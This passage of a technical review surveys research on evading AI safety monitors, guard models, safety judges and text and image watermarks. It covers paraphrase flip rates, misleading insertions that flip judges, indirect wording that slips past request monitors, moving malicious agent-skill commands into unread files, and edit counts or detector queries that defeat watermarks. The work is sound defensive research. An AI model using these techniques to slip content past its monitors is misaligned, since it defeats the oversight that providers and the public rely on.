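| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

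The first column matters most to an editor, because each flip there lets through a text that the guard had confidently flagged. Flips in the last column are false alarms, which are rare. The difference may arise because flagged answers have unusual wording, so most changes move their scores towards those of ordinary text.

The label flip rate counts an answer if any of its paraphrases flips the verdict, so it can be much higher than the chance that a single paraphrase succeeds. If an answer had ten paraphrases, each with an independent 1 in 15 chance of flipping the verdict, the rate would be about 50%. The figures in the first column may be imprecise. Several look like fractions with small denominators (35.71% is 5/14, for example, and 53.12% is 17/32), which suggests that the guards scored few answers as confidently unsafe.

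A bigger concern is that the paraphrases may not have kept their original meaning. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and checked the paraphrases. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model approved at its basic setting were close in meaning. Requiring the model to be 98% confident raised this to 92%, but it then missed more than nine in ten of the pairs it should have approved. Only about a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were close in meaning, so the model's approvals are probably more reliable for deliberate paraphrases. Some errors still remained, including one of the paper's example pairs, which equates an instruction to keep everyone out with one to keep out only people without permission. A guard that scores those two instructions differently may be right.

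Handwritten refusals avoid this problem, since people checked that they all declined the request. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of 19 rewordings an average score above 0.95, but for 12 of them, the score on at least one prompt differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9. Wording alone can therefore move this guard's score across almost its whole range. Because the refusals are harmless, these results don't show how often a harmful answer would pass.

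The paraphrases also weren't adversarial, because the model wrote them to preserve meaning and tone, without access to the guard's scores. An editor who searched for a passing version would probably find one more often than these rates suggest. However, some of the flips in the table may come from answers that became less harmful when paraphrased.

### Training a guard to give consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all paraphrases of an answer alike. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a single target p̂ and adjusted the guard to reduce

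(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

This needs no human labels, but it needs a sensible target, because a guard that passes everything also never changes its verdict. Using the average score as the target made scores drift towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, by about 1%.

Under their preferred rule, the target depends on how the scores are spread after conversion to log-odds. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which pulls those few down. If a few score much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

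With this rule, the average flip rate across the three score groups fell from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. The larger Llama Guard had the smallest proportional drop, from 44.5% to 24.7%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

A guard can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. The smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training but was still right on only 49% of the benchmark. The target rule can also reinforce a mistake. If a guard wrongly passes most paraphrases of a harmful answer and catches a few, the rule treats those few as outliers, and the guard is trained to pass them too.

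The researchers also tested four styles that the guards hadn't seen in training. Flips among confidently unsafe answers became rarer for all six guards, but still affected 17% to 37% of them. For three guards, flips among confidently safe answers became more common, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. These three would therefore raise more false alarms about harmless text in an unfamiliar style.

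Comparisons within a score group need care, because training can change which answers are in the group. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which here moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. At a cutoff of 0.5, it therefore can't change any verdict, so it neither helps nor hinders an editor. Yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%, because rescaling changed which answers counted as ambiguous.

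### Harmful answers in a new style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges, which are models that decide whether an output is harmful, either for research or as part of a live monitor. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs in three styles each. To check whether the harmful outputs were still harmful after rewriting, people labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels. The new labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful outputs each judge missed.

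| Judge | Original | As a list | As a news report | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The list style slightly improved every judge's overall accuracy. The story style made three judges more lenient, so they missed more harmful outputs but also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard became slightly stricter, raising nine false alarms on stories compared with six on the originals.

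Two differences between the tests may explain why Llama Guard was stable here but had high flip rates under paraphrase. Eiras and colleagues tried one version per style, whereas the label flip rate counts a flip if any paraphrase in a set changes the label. They also used outputs from jailbreak tests, where the harm is usually plainer than in ToxiGen's remarks about social groups.

When Eiras and colleagues added misleading text around the outputs and left the harmful parts in place, WildGuard missed all 50. It had been the most accurate judge on the original outputs, so its accuracy on ordinary text did not predict how it would handle altered text.

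Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of addition more systematically in *Style Over Substance*. They placed one of nine fixed texts before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, left the original wording unchanged, and had eight judges score the results. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the judge scored identical input differently, to separate real effects from chance.

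Most judges hardly changed their verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable. One addition turned 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", although repeated runs gave different verdicts on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. A different addition flipped 12.3% of the correct verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a guard model made for live use. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another such model, no addition changed more than 1.2% of verdicts, which was within its noise. The additions with the largest effects made new claims about the reply or its purpose. Additions that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of the two vulnerable judges' verdicts.

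A single insertion therefore sometimes gets a text past these judges with all its harmful content intact. Running the judge again wouldn't help much, since Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake in all three runs on 11.9% of replies. Changing the grading instructions helped far more. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether usable harmful content was present, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. The original instructions were already to judge content and not tone, so small differences in how a provider words the policy can matter a great deal.

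### Errors that several monitors share

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a provider could catch most of what any one monitor misses by running several, as it could if their mistakes were unrelated. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that four models produced under five kinds of attack, and compared them with four safety judges' verdicts. On a balanced subset, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

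That figure overstates how poorly the judges perform in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had already classified as harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless output in the set, and the set lacked refusals that are easy to recognise as harmless. The researchers also tested the judges on unfamiliar kinds of output, but did not rewrite any of them.

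Its more useful finding here is that, for some kinds of harmful request, the judges nearly all agreed and were still usually wrong. Three of them were right on 51–59% of outputs overall, but on only 17–30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match human ratings either.

These mistakes also affect how researchers count successful evasions. In a quality-checked walk on a harmful answer, a judge has to confirm that each draft is still harmful. If the judge labels harmless text as harmful, the walk can remove the harmful content without being stopped, and the monitor may correctly pass the result. An experiment that relied on the judge alone would count this as a successful evasion.

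*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors that screen requests share errors. It examines the gap between harm and its measurement more closely than the output studies do, though it doesn't test outputs. It used 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a plain and a blunt version with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones.

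Seven monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts, then scored the requests. On the indirect versions, every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered, where a miss matters most, than of those it refused. The monitors caught 4–55% of the answered requests and 26–71% of the refused ones.

Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered a softer version of each. The best single monitor missed 153 of these softer versions. All seven monitors together missed 184 when their combined false positive rate was held to 1%, because each then needed a stricter threshold. When each monitor kept its own threshold, the best pair missed only 108, but the pair's false positive rate rose to 1.8%. At that rate, the best monitor alone would have missed 116, so adding the second monitor caught only 8 more.

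For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one of Gemma's answers harmful. A monitor that read the answers would have had another chance to catch them. The study doesn't show how often it would have succeeded, since an answer can be explicit even when the request is not.

### Blunt wording as a stand-in for harm

The monitors and the model seem to have failed on the same requests because both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm. The study tested this inside one monitor, Qwen3Guard, which flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Without changing the text, the experiment added the average difference between the indirect and blunt versions of other requests to Qwen3Guard's internal activations. Qwen3Guard then flagged all of the indirect requests. A random change of the same size had no effect, but a difference calculated entirely from harmless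 requests raised the rate to 96%, which suggests that looking blunt was nearly enough for this monitor to classify a request as harmful.

Retraining could weaken this link. The study trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, resetting the threshold each time so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
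|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with harmless requests that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

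Training the guard only on harmful examples of indirect wording taught it to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless examples in the same three versions removed most of that problem and kept most of the gain. None of the retrained guards handled innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, as well as the original did (last column).

Adding 1,350 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a common way to reduce false alarms, could do more damage. When the study trained the guard on these and on the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard caught only 4% of the indirect requests that were answered. Nearly all the indirect wording in its training data was now labeled "safe", so it learned to ignore requests phrased that way. A guard can learn to rely on a style that appears with only one label, whether that label is "safe" or "harmful".

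This training resembles Pinneri and Louizos's, since both show the guard different wordings of the same content. It also includes labels for which content is harmful, so unlike training for consistency alone, it can correct a mistake that the guard makes on every version.

### Rewrites that leave the evidence in place

Paraphrasing has little effect on some monitors. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find malicious "skills" (files of instructions that people share for AI agents to follow). A skill might contain instructions for formatting a report, or hidden instructions to send passwords to a stranger. Another model rewrote 200 malicious skills in two ways, and four trained versions of SkillScreen scored the results. The stricter threshold in the table is set to catch 99% of malicious skills, but it also flags more than a fifth of harmless ones.

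| Version of the skill | Caught at the default threshold | Caught at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Every sentence paraphrased | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Commands moved to another file, remaining text made neutral | 67.5% | 87.0% |

No version of SkillScreen lost more than one percentage point to paraphrase. But the paraphrases left every command, web address and piece of code unchanged, so the strongest evidence was still there. In the last row, that evidence was in a file that SkillScreen didn't read. The second rewrite also changed the tone of the remaining text, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from moving the commands. The skills were still malicious, since an agent that followed them would run the same commands from the other file.

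Huang and colleagues conclude that SkillScreen responds to what a skill does, not to how it is worded, but another of their results weakens this claim. SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills from one test source, of which 90 were harmless and 90 malicious. These skills were built from the same template, and the harmless ones differed from the malicious ones only in their commands. SkillScreen may have learned to recognise the general look of suspicious files as well as their commands, and a paraphrase could leave that look unchanged too.

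A package-level monitor also reads the accompanying files, so it could read the moved commands. Huang and colleagues trained one that caught 99% of malicious packages and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones in a test with familiar sources, but they did not test it on the rewritten skills.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, also found small effects from rewording. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They changed only the request. As a control, they measured how many verdicts changed when they altered only the spacing. None of six kinds of English rewording changed the verdicts of a general-purpose model by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond this control. Purpose-built guards were somewhat less stable, with average effects of 1.3 to 3.5 points.

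Translating the request had a larger effect on small and specialised guards, especially with less widely used languages. The most sensitive guard changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. The effects were also uneven, with one translated request leading a guard to block 92% of the agent's steps instead of 12%.

This stability is not good evidence that the guards would resist a rewritten output, because the action they judged stayed the same. The most stable guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when the researchers hid the request, so its verdicts did not depend on the only text that changed. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the judged text itself, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

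### From one rewrite to a long walk

Nearly all these tests change a text once or make several separate versions of the same original. They show that there is often a similar text the monitor doesn't flag, but not how many small edits it would take to reach one while checking quality along the way.

For an editor, a flip rate of 50% could mean either that any answer will pass after about 15 paraphrases on average, or that half the answers pass easily and the other half never do. The actual pattern is probably between these two, as it was for the AI-text detectors that Sadasivan and colleagues tested.

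A walk could work better or worse than repeated paraphrasing. It can move further from the original because each edit starts from the last accepted draft, but a single small edit changes less than a full paraphrase, and a strict judge would reject any edit that removed what made the answer useful. To measure the exit time, researchers would have to start walks from answers that people agree are harmful, record when each walk first passes the monitor, and have people check that the text that passes is still harmful and just as useful. None of these studies did this.

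## Which monitor designs resist accumulated small edits

A monitor that still flags an output after any single small edit may miss it after a hundred. This depends on the shape of the set of outputs it flags, and above all on whether edits that preserve quality can move an output to the edge of that set.

### Regions with a guaranteed margin

For some monitors, one can prove that no set of r edits to a particular text will change the verdict. The largest r for which this can be proved is the text's certified radius. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed a way to prove this for malware detectors, and it also works for text. The monitor makes many copies of the text and deletes each word from each copy with probability p. An ordinary classifier then judges each copy, and the monitor flags the text if the share of copies flagged is above a threshold.

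Suppose someone replaces r words. Compare thinned copies of the old and new texts that have lost the same positions. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced words. The two copies are then identical, so the classifier has to give them the same verdict. Only the remaining copies can get different verdicts, so r edits can shift the score by at most

1 − pʳ.

The same limit applies to insertions and deletions, because a word that appears in only one of the two texts also drops out with probability p.

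With p = 0.9, six edits can lower the score by at most 0.47, and seven by at most 0.52. A score of 0.99 therefore stays above a threshold of 0.5 after six edits but may not after seven, so the certified radius is six. A more confident classifier wouldn't help, since the radius would still be six even if it flagged every copy. At this threshold the radius can't exceed about 0.69/(1 − p), so a larger radius requires deleting more of the text.

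The results in *RS-Del* fit this formula closely. The table is for a collection of Windows programs, where each edit changes one byte.

| Share of bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy on unedited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

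Programs are so redundant that a classifier can work with one byte in 200. But the files are very large, and the median margin at that setting is only about 0.06% of a file.

Text tolerates less deletion. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied the method to five text classification tasks, deleting 80% to 95% of the words. The median radius was two words for news topics and film reviews, six for spam and one collection of unreliable news, and eight for a second such collection, whose articles averaged 385 words. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and fell most for film reviews, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning. Classifying each text took 1,000 thinned copies, and calculating its radius took 4,000 more. A live monitor could skip the radius calculation, but at a deletion rate of 90% the 1,000 copies used for classification still contain as many words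 as 100 full copies of the text.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that the expected number of remaining words stays roughly constant. Compared with fixed deletion rates, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. If about 23 words remain regardless of length, a 1,000-word text can have a margin of up to 29 substitutions, or about 3% of its words.

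A monitor mainly needs a margin on the flagged side, since few people want their harmless text flagged. Lowering the threshold widens this margin. In *RS-Del*, this increased the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as many as 582 without lowering overall accuracy. A radius that large implies a threshold of about 5%. In the example with p = 0.9, the same threshold would cover 26 edits instead of six. But the monitor would flag any text in which the classifier flagged more than one in twenty fragments, which could cause many false positives on tasks less clear-cut than malware detection.

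### Why a long walk outruns the margin

A certified radius of six guarantees that a walk stays in the flagged region for its first six edits, but it gives no protection after that. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran walks of 1,000 word edits on texts of about 650 words, far beyond any margin that CERT-ED or AdaptDel could offer. Drafts with lower scores also have smaller radii, so the margin shrinks as the walk approaches the edge of the flagged region. If the editor can see the score, smoothing might even help the editor, because a score that changes gradually can show which edits are making progress.

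Smoothing may still make evasion harder in practice. The *RS-Del* experiments included six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four of which made changes well outside the certified radius. Of the six attacks, four evaded the smoothed detector less often than the ordinary one.

Better engineering can widen the margin only as far as the concentration bound for freely chosen words allows. If a monitor flags 99% of random 1,000-word texts, at most 1% of those texts can have a certified radius of 96 or more, whatever method the monitor uses.

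A wide margin can also be undesirable. *RS-Del* gives the example of a sentence about someone who likes cats, which is one word away from a sentence about someone who hates them. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one at the first sentence has to give both the same label, so it is wrong about one. Similarly, a content monitor with a wide margin around a harmful answer flags any harmless text inside that margin. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that the number of edits is only a proxy for whether the meaning is preserved.

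### Features the editor has to keep

If acceptable edits can't change the property that a monitor detects, the text stays flagged after any number of them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) looks for such properties in malicious PDF files. It calls a feature conserved if changing that feature alone would break the file's malicious function. For example, a file that runs a harmful script on opening needs an entry that launches the script. A missing author's name isn't conserved, even if most malicious files lack one, because an attacker can add a name without affecting the script.

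The main test was EvadeML, a search program that works much like a quality-checked walk. It randomly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. It also uses the detector's score to decide which versions to develop further. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which the search failed.

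| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on files the search produced | Retrained on simulated changes to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% |

The simulations in the last column changed the detector's list of features directly, without producing a working file. Many of the simulated files could not have existed or would have been harmless. When Tong and colleagues kept the conserved features fixed in the simulation, this less demanding training became effective for the structural detectors as well. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were fragile against other attacks, while those trained with the improved simulation withstood all the others tested.

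The two PDFRate rows differ only in how the detector records its features. One version records an item's count or size, and the other records only whether the item is present. Switching from the first to the second raised resistance from 2% to 100%, which surprised the researchers. This is plausibly because small edits can shift a count gradually, but removing every instance of a necessary item breaks the file.

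Harmless files often contain conserved features too, so a detector that flagged every file with a script would raise many false alarms. Tong and colleagues found that ordinary statistical methods for selecting features failed to identify the conserved ones, partly because of this overlap. The detector also has to recognise the feature in every form, because PDF allows more than one spelling of the same internal name, and a detector that checks for only one can miss an item that still works.

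Both problems are worse for text. The conserved features of a harmful answer are the facts or steps it must convey to be useful, but people can express these in many ways, and many of them also appear in textbooks. No one can run an answer in an isolated environment to see whether it does harm, so someone has to judge. Consistency training, which teaches a guard to score paraphrases alike, aims to learn the conserved features without listing them.

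### Watermarks carried by meaning

A watermark can also depend on a sentence's meaning, which changes more slowly than its wording. *SemTrace* (2026) describes two such schemes, SemStamp and k-SemStamp. Both use a model that represents each sentence as a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. SemStamp divides this space with random planes, while k-SemStamp groups similar sentences into clusters. A secret key determines which regions are marked, and the writing model redrafts each sentence until a draft lands in a marked region. If a quarter of the regions were marked and drafts were equally likely to land in any region, the model would need about four drafts per sentence.

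A paraphrase that keeps a sentence in its region does not change that sentence's contribution to the score. Paraphrasing a whole paragraph does more damage because it can merge, split or reorder sentences, and the regions that count for one sentence depend on the sentence before it. *PMark* (2025) tested a newer scheme, also called PMark, against paragraph-level paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, a setting where the paper calls most existing methods "nearly powerless". One version of the scheme still caught more than 75% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, on two models and two collections of text.

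*SemTrace* is designed to show whether a language model has had access to a protected document. Each bit of its hidden signal corresponds to a pair of alternative factual claims, and the detector checks which one a later text implies. Rewording can't remove a bit unless it changes or drops the claim.

Semantic watermarks and retrieval from a database of stored outputs work best against edits that preserve meaning. But a series of small edits checked only for quality can gradually change an essay's points. The watermark theorem applies to semantic watermarks too, because a random key picks the marked regions, and retrieval has the same weakness. Both designs still slow the editor down, because changing an essay's argument through small edits takes much longer than changing its words.

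### Watermarks with error correction

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after part of it is damaged. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, designed codes that also look like random bits to anyone without the key. A provider can replace the random bits that a language model uses with a codeword, and the resulting text is practically indistinguishable from ordinary output. The detector estimates the bits from the text and checks whether they are a damaged codeword.

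Some codeword errors occur before anyone edits the text. When two options are equally likely, the codeword bit decides between them and the detector can read it back, but when the model is almost certain of its choice, the text reveals almost nothing about the bit. Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, split word choices into yes-or-no decisions and found that 36% of GPT-2's were nearly certain, compared with 65% for Llama-2-7B. The code has to correct these errors as well as those the editor introduces.

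For substitutions, *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proves that a detector can recognise a codeword after an attacker has flipped any fraction of its bits below one half, even if the attacker has seen other codewords. If the attacker can also query the detector, a modified code withstands any fraction below one quarter. Francati and colleagues also found a limit of one half for two-symbol watermarks.

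A long walk approaches that limit. Suppose a text carries one clean code bit in each of n positions, and each edit picks a position at random and redraws its bit by coin toss. About half of the redrawn bits will match the old ones, so it takes about 0.69n edits to flip a quarter of all the bits and about 2.3n to flip 45%. For a text with 1,000 positions, that is roughly 690 and 2,300 edits. Error correction that withstands light or even heavy editing can therefore still fail if the walk continues until nearly every bit has been redrawn.

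Inserting or deleting a word shifts every later bit out of place. Christ and Gunn's scheme can handle random deletions but not ones chosen by an attacker. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, solved this by making each token represent a position in the codeword, so the detector doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Their watermark survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an attacker chooses them. But it requires each token to carry much more randomness than real text provides, which is only about one bit per word.

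*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee with realistic amounts of randomness, even against an attacker who knows the key and has unlimited computing power. But for text with randomness α per token, the fraction of edits the watermark is guaranteed to survive is on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the randomness divides that fraction by about 128. The claim that the watermark is undetectable rests on an unproved conjecture about scrambled codewords.

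Other versions let a provider publish the key for creating codewords while keeping the detection key secret. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such code for binary symbols that survives arbitrary edits, but the number of edits it can withstand grows more slowly than the text's length. If that number grew as the square root of the length, for example, a text of 10,000 symbols would tolerate about 100 edits (1%), and a text of a million symbols about 1,000 (0.1%).

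These guarantees are consistent with the watermark theorem. Christ and colleagues cite it as the reason they limit the number of edits, since someone who can produce a fresh answer of equal quality can always escape detection.

The codes also need long outputs to be secure. Liu and Sakzad studied the code behind the α⁷ result and found a test that detects its watermark without the key. For 300-word responses, the test needs between 2²⁹ (about 540 million) and 2⁵⁸ of them. Cryptographers usually want at least 2¹²⁸, which would require responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 from Llama-2-7B. The test doesn't remove the watermark. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes a stronger attack on Christ and Gunn's earlier code. According to Liu and Sakzad's summary, that attack detected watermarks on real models with about four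 million operations and recovered part of the key.

### Hidden boundaries

A monitor with a narrow margin may still resist small edits if the editor can't tell which ones bring the output closer to getting past it. The most developed work on this is on images. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from thousands of random numbers and turns them into a picture. A watermark can use a codeword to set the sign of each number. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then checks their signs. An attacker who does the same can see which small changes would damage the codeword most.

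*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) hides this information by applying a secret rotation to the starting numbers. It proves that an attacker who sees many watermarked images but can't use the detector does no better than someone who adds random noise of the same total size. That protection is weaker now that companies are opening their detectors to outsiders. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows that an attacker can work out the fixed rotation from enough of the detector's verdicts, about 268 million for one version of Stable Diffusion. Knowing the rotation exposes every image that shares it.

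Lee and Chang's new scheme adds a fresh rotation of half the numbers for each image and uses the long-term rotation to hide it, so what an attacker learns from one image is of little use on the next. They proved that an attacker with any practical number of queries, all submitted in advance, has at most a negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker may be able to tell the two halves apart and put all the noise into one. Noise of total size ε spread over half the numbers disturbs each as much as noise of total size √2·ε spread over all of them.

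The protection adds fairly little overhead. It needs about 25% more memory than the fixed rotation. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it adds 0.1 seconds to the 2.5 seconds it takes to make an image, and decoding takes 0.2 seconds. Image quality was about the same as without a watermark. The designer can choose a low false positive rate, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, by requiring enough signs to match. The detector still recognised 93% of images after heavy JPEG compression.

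The proof doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. Lee and Chang describe how such an attacker could probably recover both rotations, but they leave a full defence to future work. They suggest slowing these attackers with delays and limits on each account, since queries that depend on one another can't all run at once. An editor who checks a text after every edit and stops when it passes also chooses each query after seeing the previous answer.

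Hiding the monitor's boundary doesn't affect a walk that makes random edits without feedback. Under the theorem, a clever attacker can do no better than adding random noise, but this walk already makes its edits at random. The walk also has no limit on total distortion, as long as it preserves quality.

### What limiting queries achieves

In the toy space with an impartial judge, the editor needs roughly three times as many edits when it can't see the verdicts (230 instead of 72), which is a minor obstacle for a program.

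Query limits matter far more when nearly everything the walk produces is flagged. If the walk starts from a typical draft and the editor may check q drafts, the chance that any of them passes is at most about

q · (1 − π(F)),

where π(F) is the flagged share. With the judge that prefers marked words, the flagged share was 99.985%. An editor with 100 checks would have at most a 1.5% chance of finding a text that passes, however long the walk runs between checks. With unlimited checks, the same editor would eventually succeed. Limits on queries are thus a much better defence for a content monitor with few errors than for a watermark, which has to pass nearly everything written without its key.

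### The designs compared

The costs and guarantees in the table come from different kinds of data, so they show what type of protection each design offers but not how the designs rank. In the first row, p is the deletion probability.

| Design | What an edit changes | Guarantee | Known weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion smoothing | The score, by at most 1 − p per edit | No change of verdict within the certified radius, typically two to eight words for text | Longer series of edits; single words that reverse the meaning | About 1,000 thinned copies per text; up to five points of accuracy |
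| Conserved features | Other features, while the necessary ones remain | None proved; strong results on malicious PDFs | Disguised features; harmless files that share them | Retraining, and a way to test whether altered files still do harm |
| Exact judgment of a program's behaviour | Nothing, if the edit preserves behaviour | The verdict never changes | Harm that appears only on untested inputs | Running each program; some may never finish |
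| Semantic watermark | Sometimes a sentence's region of meaning | None proved; PMark caught over 75% after one paraphrase | Gradual changes of meaning that don't lower quality | Several drafts per sentence; 1% false positives in PMark's test |
| Error-correcting watermark | A few bits of the codeword | Detection up to a set fraction of errors | Edits that add up to more than that fraction; predictable text | Long outputs; negligible false positives in theory |
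| Rotation that changes with each image | The codeword, in directions the attacker can't choose | Advance queries give no real advantage over noise √2 times as large | Queries that build on earlier answers; walks without feedback | 25% more memory than a fixed rotation; a fraction of a second to a few seconds per image |
| Limit on queries | The same as without the limit | A low chance of passing if nearly all drafts are flagged | Little effect if most drafts pass | Fewer checks for honest users |
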